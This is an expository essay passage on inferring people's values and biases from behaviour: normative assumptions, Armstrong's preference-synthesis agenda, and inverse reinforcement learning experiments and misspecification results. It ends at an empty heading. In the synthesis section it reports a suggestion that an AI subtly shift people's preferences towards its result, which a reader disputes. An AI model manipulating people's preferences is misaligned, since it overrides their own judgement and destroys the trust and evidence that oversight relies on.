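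One strange pair is still possible, in which the man wants the sword, wants to hide this, and is so bad at lying that he always tells the truth. To exclude it, Armstrong lets the man do something to affect which gift he gets. If he tries to get the sword and is glad when it comes, he can't be anti-rational about everything. He could still be rational about gifts and anti-rational about speech, but that requires a more complicated planner. Simplicity was no help in choosing between a pair and its negation, but it begins to help once we know from his regret which gift he wants.

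The regret assumption can also identify a mistake that someone makes almost every time. The Boltzmann formula implies that a dieter who eats cake at nine parties out of ten prefers cake. But if she is miserable after all nine, the regret assumption implies that eating it was a mistake each time, and many of her friends would agree.

Regret can also be misleading. A man who leaves his umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 5 per cent will regret it if it rains, although leaving it was sensible. Armstrong distinguishes regretting an outcome from regretting a decision, and only the second suggests irrationality, but people often confuse the two. They also express regret, or hide it, for social reasons. Someone unwrapping a present in front of a formal relative will probably sound pleased with it whether or not they like it. One reader of the post imagined a person who regrets every choice,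 so that we could learn nothing about their preferences from their regret.

We could add exceptions for formal relatives, bad luck and so on, but each one makes the assumption more complicated, and it worked well with the simplicity prior in its simple form. Armstrong also warns that a program with no other assumption might just minimise regret, for example by making sure nobody invites the dieter to parties.

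### Answers, emotions and stories

We could find out when regret is genuine by asking people, but then we could also ask them about their values directly. This works well for many simple questions. The dieter has little reason to mislead a host who privately asks whether she likes nuts in her chocolate. For harder questions, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017), Armstrong's next post on the subject, considers training a program to discount lies and biased answers. The program would learn from statements that people had labelled as true or misleading, but the labels are also answers from people who can lie and be biased. Armstrong thought that a definition of human values based on answers, and on answers about answers, would not be useless but would probably fail horribly in some unusual cases.

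Answers also depend on how we ask. The dieter may well say she was wrong to eat the cake if we first ask how much her health matters to her, but she may say she wasn't if we first ask whether she enjoyed the party. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study by Schuman and Ludwig as evidence that even trivial differences, such as question order, change how people assess their own values. They also cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky of the Allais paradox, in which many people's choices between gambles break a standard rule of consistency. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side.

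Armstrong's next idea was to use emotions and the stories people tell about themselves to interpret their answers. He noticed that rationality "is mainly a theory about what doesn't matter". Nobody thinks it odd to prefer cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, because the time of day affects what we want to eat. We call a change in behaviour irrational when its cause seems irrelevant, so we need some way to tell which causes are irrelevant.

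Nearly everyone calls anchoring on a random number a bias and paying more for tastier chocolate a preference. The effect of a seller's rudeness is harder to classify. In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong predicted, without running the experiment, that people would pay less to a rude seller and would disagree about whether that was a bias. The rudeness doesn't change the chocolates, but many of us would rather not reward it. He thought paying less after an insult would look perfectly rational if the sale were broadcast to the world.

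His explanation is that we think of ourselves as having a few rich emotions, such as shame and joy, rather than thousands of small unrelated wants. An insult involves our pride, but a random number involves nothing we care about, so we classify the number's effect on us as a mistake. He suggested teaching a program to recognise the main emotions and stories before letting it interpret what people say about their values.

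This handles the random number well, but a person's story about herself can be wrong. A woman who thinks she doesn't care about food may dismiss her love of cake as a quirk, when it is one of the main pleasures of her week. Armstrong admitted that our stories are inconsistent, and that different people and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies very differently.

### What others would say about her

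Armstrong also proposed treating one person's model of another as evidence about the second person's preferences and rationality. If a man turns red, shouts at you and punches you, you will conclude that he is angry with you, and so will nearly everyone else, probably including him. Armstrong's explanation for this agreement is that evolution reused much the same mental machinery for understanding ourselves and each other. This would also explain why a person who truly valued paying prices close to random numbers seems ridiculous to us, although a creature quite unlike a human could have that preference.

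The assumption works best for ordinary people in ordinary situations. Armstrong expected it to fail for people who had altered their own minds, or for artificial minds, which our minds did not evolve to understand. It can also fail between people from different cultures. A 1984 study by Joan Miller found that Americans tended to explain a person's behaviour by character, while Indians tended to explain it by circumstances. If the dieter is short with her host, one guest may conclude that she dislikes him and another that she has had a bad day.

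Sometimes most observers agree about what someone wants and are wrong. For example, people often say "he just wants money" of someone whose motives are much more mixed. One reader of Armstrong's argument gave this as a reason to think that we overestimate our ability to guess what others want. Armstrong accepted that we are worse at it than we think, but replied that we still agree with one another far more often than random agents would.

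### Can a short assumption pick out complicated values?

All of these assumptions need exceptions, but that doesn't necessarily mean writing out the person's values by hand. Armstrong showed this with a formal example in which the assumption is a small program that can read an agent's code. The program looks for one component that turns histories into numbers and another that uses those numbers to choose actions. If it can confirm that the agent always acts by running the second component on the first, it returns the first as the agent's reward function. Otherwise, it returns a reward of zero.

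A program like this might be a few thousand bits long and still return a reward function of a billion bits. It can't work on every agent, because by Rice's theorem no program can check such facts about all possible code. On a human brain, it would return zero. Armstrong hoped for a longer version containing many facts about how people work, and saw no reason it would have to be as complicated as the values it extracted.

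The example shows that a short assumption can single out complicated values. It works because the values are already written in the agent's code, so the assumption only has to specify where they are. Behaviour alone contains less information than the code, since many different programs produce the same behaviour.

An observer without access to anyone's brain might instead get the assumptions from psychology research. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong suggests that if a program already understood human concepts, it might be enough to tell it to look through a collection of this research and take it as roughly true. This would rule out, among others, every pair that treats anchoring as a preference rather than a bias. When a reader asked whether Armstrong himself, who understands human concepts, would arrive at the right assumptions this way, he said no, but thought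 he would get much closer than by other methods.

Psychologists would dispute parts of any such collection, since they disagree about which departures from textbook rationality are mistakes. The program might also misread the collection. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, a few examples labelled by people, such as "anchoring is a bias", teach the program roughly what preferences and biases are, and it can then learn the rest from psychology papers, Wikipedia and novels. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. The program then treats a psychology paper as just more human behaviour, much as we might treat a dishonest politician's speech, and learns to predict papers without learning what they are about. To understand the papers as we do, it would first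 need to understand preferences and biases, which is what it was supposed to learn from them.

Sammy Martin, replying to the post, suggested that we might need fewer labels if we compared what people do with what they approve of when a program proposes an action. People give the future less weight in their own choices than in the choices they approve of, and if their values are the same in both cases, the difference must come from bias. This would work for the dieter if she approved of a plan to leave the cake in the kitchen. But we can't tell from the difference whether her choices or her approvals are more biased. She may approve of too much self-denial because she is imagining somebody slightly more virtuous than herself.

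### Armstrong's plan for combining preferences

In 2019 Armstrong set out a research agenda for turning one person's scattered and conflicting preferences into a single utility function. According to the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), people would supply the assumptions and the method of synthesis, and an AI would do most of the inferring.

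The plan starts from *partial preferences*, which are comparisons that someone makes in her own mental model between situations that differ in one respect, such as "I'd rather be rich than poor" or "this is much worse if there are witnesses". Armstrong says that treating these comparisons as the person's preferences is a normative assumption that nothing forces us to make. Because she has never considered most of the possible comparisons, the AI would work out how she would respond to short hypothetical questions. The questions are short because long ones might create preferences that she didn't have before.

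The AI would then group similar comparisons, extend them to new situations and add them up, giving more weight to those she holds strongly and less to those about extreme or unfamiliar situations. Her preferences about her own preferences, such as wishing to be more generous, would raise or lower the weights of the others.

Suppose the dieter's preference for cake over fruit counts for 2, and her preference for keeping to her diet counts for 3. She is then better off without the cake by 1. If she also wishes she cared less about her weight, and this halves the second number to 1.5, she is better off with the cake by 0.5. If she wishes as well that food had less hold over her, and this halves the first number to 1, she is better off without the cake again, by 0.5. The result depends on which of these wishes the questions bring out and how much each one counts.

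Armstrong wanted an adequate result, not an elegant one, and expected that many ways of combining a person's preferences would avoid disaster. If someone wants to marry a particular person only because he wrongly thinks it will make him happy and respected, the synthesis would keep his desire for happiness and respect and drop his desire for the marriage. If someone's preferences are cruel, the synthesis would be cruel too.

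One reader preferred a world with more happy minds, but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a happy mind, and did not see how machine learning could extend such a preference to every possible world. Armstrong agreed that it couldn't yet. He thought this problem belonged to an earlier step, working out what the symbols in someone's head refer to. He also expected that people would almost inevitably disagree when a machine told them what they really preferred. He suggested involving them in the process and perhaps, if the result was safe enough, having the AI subtly shift their preferences towards it. Another reader replied that people who discovered this would trust the AI less. Shifting their preferences would also undermine the plan, because their agreement would no longer be evidence that the AI had understood them.

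Armstrong gave the plan at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to safe AI, and a 95 per cent chance of producing some ideas useful to other approaches. His later posts mostly returned to the first step, separating preferences from biases, and his account of the pessimistic scenario a year later shows he did not consider it solved. Another later post, *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, looks for the missing assumptions in programs trained on human writing.

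### Rationality, limited thinking and reflection

The oldest such assumption is that people are rational. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) shows what this assumption can and can't do. A man is bidding for chocolate in an auction where his best strategy is to bid exactly what the chocolate is worth to him. Say he bids about 3 for milk chocolate, which the auctioneer calls sweet, and about 1 for dark, which the auctioneer calls sour. Both bids go up a little if he has just heard a high number and down a little if he has just heard a low one.

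He may prefer milk chocolate. He may prefer dark, but bid too much when he hears the word "sweet" and too little when he hears "sour". Or he may prefer dark when nobody describes it, but actually enjoy chocolate more when someone calls it sweet. In each case, the number may affect his bid because he is biased or because he likes naming prices close to numbers he has heard, which makes six possible explanations.

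If we assume that the bidder is perfectly rational, only two explanations of his bids remain, and in both he enjoys naming prices close to numbers he has heard. Hardly anyone believes he does. If we assume only that he is roughly rational, we can doubt that he prefers dark chocolate, since he consistently bids three times as much for milk. But the numbers he hears change his bids so little that the effect could still be either a bias or a taste.

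To test which explanation is right, we could let him choose the number that the auctioneer announces. If he enjoys naming nearby prices, he should ask for a low number and save money. If he is biased, he should pick his own valuation or not care. Armstrong points out that this test assumes that people want money and are fairly good at getting it. Without those assumptions, we could explain any choice of number by adding another taste. They are good assumptions about people, but a program wouldn't get them from the bids.

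*Resource rationality* is the assumption that people make the best use of limited time and attention. Lieder et al. apply it to numerical estimates in *Burn-in, Bias, and the Rationality of Anchoring*. In their model, someone starts from an initial value, adjusts it step by step, and stops when further thought is no longer worth the time.

In a simplified version, suppose the right answer is 20, each step halves the remaining error, and the penalty is 1 per unit of error and 2 per step. Someone who starts at 100 does best to stop after five steps, at 22.5. Someone who starts at 0 does best to stop after three, at 17.5. The starting number affects both answers, although neither person likes being near it and neither could have done better by thinking for longer. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2018) developed the same idea.

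This assumption counts against planners whose mistakes save no effort. The anti-greedy planner, for example, has to compare all the actions to find the worst one, which is as much work as finding the best. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that resource rationality could in theory explain many biases, but they think it extremely difficult to apply in practice. They also object that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false. The second objection applies to claims that our biases were optimal for our ancestors. It has less force against the model of estimation, but there the researchers supply the value themselves by assuming that people want accurate answers.

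It is also hard to know how much of a burden thinking is. On the lapse reading, eating the cake leaves the dieter 1 worse off overall. If the burden of thinking about tomorrow in the middle of a party is more than 1, she does better to eat the cake without thinking. If it is less than 1, she should have thought. Her behaviour at the party is the same in both cases, and if we can set the burden freely, we can make almost any behaviour look rational.

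Another approach defines a person's values as the ones she would endorse on reflection. The best-known version is John Rawls's *reflective equilibrium*, in which someone adjusts her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they agree. This definition rules out the degenerate pairs, since few people would conclude on reflection that they wanted nothing, or that they hated everything they did. It also gives a plausible account of some biases. Armstrong describes an agent that avoids seeing a number whenever it knows the number will influence it. Such an agent seems to regard the influence as a bias.

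Armstrong and Mindermann think reflective equilibrium is underdefined and disputed. It is unclear how long the person should reflect, what she should read and whom she should talk to. The dieter may end up endorsing the cake if she spends a month with friends who think dieting is a waste of a life, or the diet if she spends it with her doctor. Armstrong also worried that people who reflected for a very long time might drift to values they would now reject, so he did not define his synthesis as what a person would end up endorsing.

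### Who chooses?

Since no observation can confirm a normative assumption, Armstrong regards these assumptions as part of the definition of a person's reward function, not as a way of discovering it. One reader pointed out that this takes for granted that there are no moral facts to discover, and that someone who believes in such facts could use the same assumptions. Armstrong saw little practical difference between choosing an assumption because it agrees with our intuitions and believing it is true for the same reason.

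The choice often goes unnoticed. In one of Armstrong's examples, programmers build a detector for clickbait, meaning articles whose headlines people click on and then wish they hadn't. They collect examples, train the program and adjust it until the results look right. To them this feels like debugging, but each time they decide that an article is clickbait, they are judging what its readers really want. Most readers may agree with them, but where people's judgements differ, the programmers will have taken a side without realising it.

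Some of these assumptions are hardly moral choices. Almost nobody will object to assuming that the dieter doesn't hate everything she does. But once the degenerate pairs are gone, the remaining assumptions decide between answers that reasonable people defend. When her host decides whether to trust her choices at the party or her regret the next morning, he is partly deciding how much say she should have at the party over her later self. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any account of someone's values and biases contains information about whoever produced it, including their culture, their personality and how the question was put to them. This is still true if the dieter produces the account herself, but at least the culture and personality are then her own.

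## What happens when programs learn values and biases together?

Several research groups have written programs that infer a person's values and biases from the same behaviour. The programs differ mainly in their normative assumptions and in how much those assumptions leave to be inferred from the data. Most of the tests use simulated people, because the experimenters can then choose the person's values and check whether the program finds them.

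### A short list of biases

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman wrote down the possible biases in advance. The walker in their example can eat at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or either of two branches of a doughnut shop. On her way to the café, she gives in to temptation and goes into one of the branches. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started.

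The program assumes that she divides the value of anything $d$ steps away by $1 + kd$, where $k$ measures her impatience, and that she usually picks the option with the highest resulting value. She may or may not foresee how her preferences will change as she gets closer, and she may be wrong about which places are open. Each place has an immediate value and a delayed one, so a doughnut can be pleasant now and unpleasant later. Before the walk, the program treats all values, beliefs and degrees of impatience within fixed limits as equally likely.

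Suppose $k$ is 1, a doughnut is worth 10 when she eats it and −6 one step later, and a meal at the café is worth 10 with no later effect. The nearer doughnut branch is two steps away, the farther branch is three, and the café is one step past the farther branch. At the start, she values the café at $10/5 = 2$ and the nearer branch at $10/3 - 6/4 \approx 1.8$, so she heads for the café. At the door of the farther branch, which is on her route, she values a doughnut at $10 - 6/2 = 7$ and the café at $10/2 = 5$. She goes in, although the café is worth 10 in total and the doughnut only 4.

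An observer who knew everything except the café's value could work out that it is between about 9 and 14. If it were lower, she would have gone to the nearer branch, and if it were higher, she would have walked past the door.

The real program has to infer all of these numbers together. The researchers gave it three walks, two ending at the doughnut shop and one in which the walker took a long way round to the café. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that she prefers the café. A version that allowed only for random mistakes inferred that she prefers doughnuts and counted the trip to the café as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 per cent thought she preferred the café. This is weak support for the program, since nearly half of them disagreed and those who agreed could share a false assumption. Evans and colleagues wanted future work to find a better standard than human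 judgement.

The program is more convincing when it compares explanations. A walker who goes into the further doughnut branch may have given in to temptation, but she may also like that branch better or not know that the nearer one is open. When people saw a single walk and wrote their own explanations, they mentioned preferences and mistaken beliefs more often than temptation, and the program ranked the explanations the same way. As in the worked example, temptation explains the walk only if the café's value falls within a fairly narrow range, so Bayes' rule makes that explanation less probable.

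These results depend on the short list of possible walkers, which leaves out anti-rational ones. The researchers also decided that the total without any discount for delay is what she really prefers. That decision makes going into the shop a lapse, and no observed walk could have confirmed that the decision was right.

### Learning the planner from examples

A list of biases is little help if the person's bias isn't on it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline, and still misses the deadline because he underestimated how long writing takes. A program that knows only about impatience might conclude that he enjoys long nights of writing, and might then delete his draft so that he can enjoy writing it again.

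They tried to learn the planner from data instead. Their planner is a neural network that takes in a map and a reward for each square, and returns the probability of each move. Training can adjust either the network or the rewards, with the other held fixed, until the predicted moves match the person's.

The researchers first assumed that a person plans in the same way on many similar maps, even if she wants different things on each. This makes it harder for a simple planner to fit her behaviour by treating every map as a special case. It doesn't rule out the negated pair, which fits her behaviour on every map, so they needed another assumption and tried two candidates.

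One assumption was that the person's rewards are known on some maps. The program trains the network on 7,000 maps with known rewards, then holds the network fixed and infers the rewards on 1,000 others. The other assumption was that the person plans fairly well. The program generates 7,000 maps with rewards, computes the perfect route on each, and trains the network to imitate a perfect planner. It then uses the person's behaviour on 8,000 maps with unknown rewards to make a first guess at those rewards, and finally adjusts the network and the rewards together.

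Shah and colleagues tested both methods on twelve simulated people in 14-by-14 grids, each with rewards in seven squares. Six of the people planned without noise. One planned perfectly, two were impatient but only one of them foresaw it, one looked only a short way ahead, one overestimated the chance that its moves would succeed, and one underestimated it. The other six had the same habits plus Boltzmann noise. Each score below is the reward a perfect planner would collect by acting on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the most available.

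| Method | Average over all twelve | Perfect planner | Perfect planner plus noise | Impatient, doesn't foresee it, plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 | 98.5 |
| Learned planner, starting near perfect | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 | 75.8 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 | 77.3 |
| Network that assumes perfect rationality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 | 52.8 |
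| Exact calculation that assumes near-perfect rationality | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 | 47.7 |
| Learned planner with neither assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. The gain was largest for some of the noisy, impatient people when the program knew some rewards. But a neural network plans only approximately, and the resulting loss was about as large as the gain from learning the bias. When the person planned perfectly, the exact calculation scored 98 per cent and the learned planners less than 90. The exact calculation also beat both learned planners on the five people who were biased but not noisy, even though it was wrong about how each of them planned. On these maps, anyone who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, whatever detours she takes. The exact calculation failed badly only when people were also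 noisy.

When the program had neither assumption and learned the planner and rewards together from scratch, it scored 2.6 per cent. Its score was the same for all twelve people, so the rewards it found can hardly have depended on whose behaviour it was trained on. Yet it was the best method for predicting what people would do. On new maps with the same rewards and different walls, it predicted 72 per cent of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the version whose planner started near perfect. Anyone choosing a method by its predictions would have picked the one with worthless rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows for this, and here it happened with an ordinary network and ordinary training.

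The method with known rewards requires someone to specify what the person wanted on thousands of maps. That is easy when the experimenter placed the rewards, but for the dieter it would mean already knowing, on many occasions, whether eating the cake was a lapse. The method also assumes that her biases are the same when we know what she wanted as when we don't, but Shah and colleagues think people's biases probably differ between kinds of task.

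### What a biased person gives away

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan show that a perfectly rational person is often not the easiest to learn from.

Suppose cake is worth 4 to a woman and we want to know whether fruit is worth 3 or 1. If she is perfectly rational, she always takes the cake in both cases, so we can't tell which it is. If she follows the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$, she takes the fruit 27 per cent of the time when it is worth 3 and 5 per cent of the time when it is worth 1. A few dozen parties would be enough to tell the difference. The less value she loses by a mistake, the more often she makes it, so we can infer the size of the loss from how often she makes the mistake.

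A steady bias can be just as revealing. On one of the grids that Chan and colleagues used, a prize worth 4 is some way off and a closer prize is worth either 1 or nothing. A rational person always goes for the 4. A short-sighted person stops at the closer prize if it is worth 1 and otherwise keeps going, so her route shows what that prize is worth to her.

They found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible sets of values. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars, whatever their values. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they went off the road to overtake. After watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, the observer gave the true values a probability of about 25 per cent, the same as before watching. After watching one who planned three steps ahead, it gave them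 about 50 per cent. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the study's measure of error.) Chan and colleagues also proved that in some environments rational behaviour reveals nothing about a person's values while Boltzmann behaviour reveals them completely.

These results show that a bias can help, but not that biases usually do. In simulations on small random environments, every kind of bias except loss aversion had some strength at which it revealed more about an agent's values than rational behaviour did, given enough data. At many other strengths, especially extreme ones, it revealed less.

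The advantage also depends on the observer having the right planner. In the fruit example, we assumed that we knew $\beta$. Otherwise, we could have inferred much less from the 27 per cent. If the observer wrongly assumes Boltzmann rationality, its inferences can be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its original probabilities. For instance, when the short-sighted woman stops at the small prize, the observer concludes that she values it nearly as much as the large one.

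An observer who knew what kind of bias a person had, but not how strong it was, often inferred the person's values much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Confusing two models of short-sightedness also did little harm.

### How wrong can a slightly wrong planner be?

No model of how people plan will ever be perfect, so it matters a lot whether a nearly correct one gives nearly correct values. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors in the standard assumptions still allow correct values to be inferred if the observer knows the person's whole policy.

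Unlike the assumption of perfect rationality, Boltzmann rationality allows for errors. Suppose a person takes every available action at least occasionally, but in each situation takes the best action more often than any other. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer a reward function that correctly identifies the best action in each situation, however oddly she behaves otherwise. If the dieter's cake-eating is a lapse, she doesn't meet this condition, because she eats the cake at most parties.

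If the observer must also rank all the other policies correctly, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong only about $\beta$. This is compatible with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that too high a $\beta$ leads to poor inferences, because Skalse and Abate's observer only needs to get the order right and has unlimited data on someone who really does follow the formula.

None of the standard assumptions is robust to a wrong discount factor, the weight that a person gives to the future. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. They proved that however small the error in the discount factor, the inferred reward function can be as far as 0.5 from the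 true one.

We can see why with a woman who goes to 71 parties out of 100. With $\beta = 1$, going is worth 0.9 more to her than staying at home. Suppose she gives a party tomorrow 0.9 of its value, and the observer thinks she gives it 0.91. The observer then looks for a party value $b$ and a journey cost $a$ such that

$$0.91\,b - a = 0.9.$$

A party worth 0.99 and a journey worth 0 would fit her behaviour, but so would a party worth 500 and a journey worth −454.1. With her true discount factor, the second answer makes going out worth $450 - 454.1 = -4.1$, so a helper who accepted that answer would keep her at home. The error grows with the size of the rewards that cancel out, and nothing in her behaviour limits their size.

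If we assume that every reward is between -2 and 2, the problem almost disappears. The observer's estimates of the value of going out then fall between 0.88 and 0.91, and the true value is 0.9. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible reward functions in a way like this, but warn that the restricted set must include the true one. They prove a similar result for observers who are slightly wrong about where a person's actions lead.

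They also show that a tiny error in the observed policy can produce an inferred reward function that is almost the exact opposite of the true one. Someone who likes cake 0.01 better than fruit takes the cake 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference takes it 49.75 per cent of the time. An observer whose record is off by half a percentage point could confuse the two, even though their reward functions are 1 apart on Skalse and Abate's scale. The mistake does little harm here, because serving either person the wrong food loses only 0.01 in reward. It is more serious when the small difference is left over from large rewards that nearly cancel, like the party and the journey.

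Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also begin with a bad case, in which people can choose from a continuous range of actions. For any planner the observer assumes and any set of observed actions, the true planner can be arbitrarily close to the assumed one and still make the observer's error very large. Suppose we see a woman cut herself a slice of cake weighing exactly 83 grams. People who dislike cake might plan just as we assume, except that they find slices extremely close to 83 grams irresistible. So few slices fall in that range that their planner is almost identical to the one we assume, but if she is one of them, we would wrongly conclude that she likes cake.

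Such a person would have to be biased towards exactly the actions that the observer happens to see. Hong and colleagues prove that the error stays in proportion to the error in the planner under these conditions:

- Only one set of reward values fits the data best.
- Both the true and the assumed planner are *strongly log-concave*. Roughly, if a woman chooses chocolate more often as it becomes more valuable to her, she never goes back to vanilla as its value rises further. The constant $c$ measures how strongly the planner meets this condition.
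- We average the error over the data she is likely to produce, and over the situations she is likely to be in.

If $\theta^*$ stands for the true values, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ for the true planner's choice probabilities and $\tilde\pi$ for the assumed planner's, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big].$$

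The term on the right, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 when they are the same.

Suppose hosts press cake on their guests, so that a woman who would otherwise take it 85 per cent of the time takes it 90 per cent of the time. An observer who overlooks the pressure will infer that cake is worth 2.2 more to her than fruit, when it is worth 1.7 more. The divergence is 0.011. If we assume that the difference in value is never more than 2.2 in either direction, $c$ is about 0.06 and the formula limits the error to 0.6. The actual error is just under 0.5, so the guarantee is useful here.

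On the lapse reading, with the same limits on the values, the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ predicts that the dieter eats cake at 27 per cent of parties, but she eats it at 90 per cent. The divergence is 0.89, which makes the upper bound on the error at least 4.4. That is the whole width of the range we allowed, so the bound rules nothing out. The guarantee doesn't help here because it covers planners that are slightly wrong, and an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality is very wrong about her.

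A proportional error can still be large. Hong and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.92, the bound is 10, which is too large to be useful. In their simulations, the resulting errors grew more slowly than the errors in the planner.

Skalse and Abate object that in most real cases many reward functions fit the data equally well, which breaks the first condition. They add that Hong and colleagues leave open how often planners are strongly log-concave. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails, and they warn that anyone relying on the guarantee there could be catastrophically wrong without knowing it.

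The two sets of results are compatible because Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that holds for every reward function, including bizarre ones, while Hong and colleagues make assumptions that exclude those. Most of us would happily assume that nobody values a party at 500 and dislikes the journey almost as much, and an observer who assumes this can probably tolerate small errors about how people plan. But this is one more assumption about what people want, and it doesn't help with large errors.

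### What tests on people have added

Hong and colleagues also tested their result on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. A program had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were skilled pilots would misread where they were trying to go. The researchers gradually changed the program's model of the player from a skilled pilot towards an imitation of the ten players, and the inferred position became steadily more accurate.

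This is a good sign, but the program had to find only one number, and the researchers could check its answer because they had set the goal themselves. Chan and colleagues simulated people partly because it is so hard to check what someone wants in their own life, where the experimenter would have to trust that person's report.

Since then, the largest applications have grown much faster than their assumptions have changed. Rawat and Rust's August 2026 survey still describes both economists and machine-learning researchers as inferring preferences by assuming that people are rational. The Google Maps model has 360 million parameters, so it can describe travellers' preferences in great detail. But if most drivers take the motorway out of habit, a model that assumes they are rational will interpret their habit as a preference for the motorway.

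## Would looking inside the agent settle the matter?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns behaviour, and two programs can behave alike while working differently inside. A brain scan or a machine's source code might therefore provide the information that behaviour lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this possibility in an appendix about a hand of poker.

### Alice's call

Alice and Bob are playing Texas Hold'em, in which each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. The shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Alice holds two more kings, so she has three kings and two tens. Of the 990 pairs Bob could hold, only the other two tens would beat her, so the odds are heavily in her favour. But Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold, which means giving up the hand, but she calls, which means matching his bet and comparing hands.

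Alice may want to win money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a lot of her money. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet Alice is rational under both explanations because her beliefs differ between them too. If she wants money, she is going by the cards and expects to win, whereas if she wants Bob, she is going by his manner and expects to lose.

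Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each Alice. The first calculates a number called `P_win` from her cards and the shared cards, and calls if it is above 0.5. The second calculates `P_win` from Bob's behaviour, and calls if it is below 0.5. For example, if the first program gets 0.999 from the cards and the second gets 0.3 from Bob's confidence, both call. Anyone who reads the code can see which Alice is which.

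This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out. A computer would run the program the same way if `P_win` were called `P_lose` or `x17`. We can partly check what a variable means by running the program on other hands. If its value rises with the strength of Alice's cards and doesn't change with Bob's betting, it is an estimate based on cards, whatever its name.

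The example also assumes that Alice is rational. Neither program contains a variable for what she wants, so we have to infer it from whether she calls when the number is high or when it is low. Without assuming she is rational, the first program could belong to a woman who wants to lose and reliably picks the worse action, so the negated pair fits the code as well as it fits the behaviour.

Readers of the example objected that in real life we would soon find out what Alice wants. We could see how she responds when Bob flirts, what she tells her closest friends, and what she does after glimpsing his cards. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong answers that these tests rely on assumptions people share about one another. Without those assumptions, we would have to consider an Alice who wants love but acts in every situation exactly like one who wants money. He thinks we can tell the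 two apart by looking at their algorithms, but only if we add the normative assumption that the comparisons an agent makes in its internal models are its preferences.

### Code without labels

Armstrong later distinguished three degrees of access to an agent. With *black-box* access, we can run it in any environment and see what it does, which gives us its policy. With *white-box* access, we can also see its algorithm, including its modules and how they connect. With *structured white-box* access, we also know what the modules do, so we can label one "beliefs", another "preferences" and a third "action selector". Even with complete access at one level, we still have to infer what we would learn at the next.

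Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, if only because we can always add steps that do nothing. Armstrong thinks that preferring simple algorithms deals with this well enough, but that simplicity fails when we try to label which parts of an algorithm are beliefs and which are preferences. Suppose observations feed into a beliefs module and a preferences module, and both feed into a third that chooses actions. We can swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing the shape of the diagram. We can also call nearly the whole machine the action selector and treat the other two modules as wires leading into it. This is the indifferent planner again, and it is simpler to describe than the sensible labelling because we don't have to say where each module ends.

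We can exclude some of these labellings by adding further requirements. For example, we can require preferences to change more slowly than beliefs when new information arrives, which usually rules out swapping the two. For people we could add many more requirements, such as that a sudden change in preferences comes with a personal crisis. These requirements would come from our own understanding of beliefs and preferences, not from the diagram.

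One reader thought that this made simplicity look weaker than it is, because programs with sensible modules are often shorter. For instance, it is much easier to describe what happens when two hockey teams change ends if we treat what each team wants as a separate component. Armstrong first replied that the modules that make a description shortest are unlikely to be the ones we would call preferences. He then conceded that they might be, and that researchers should test this. Another reader asked what would happen if no module corresponded to preferences and observers had to infer them from many parts of the machine at once. Even with complete access to the code, we would then have no module to label as preferences.

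### Two candidates in the brain

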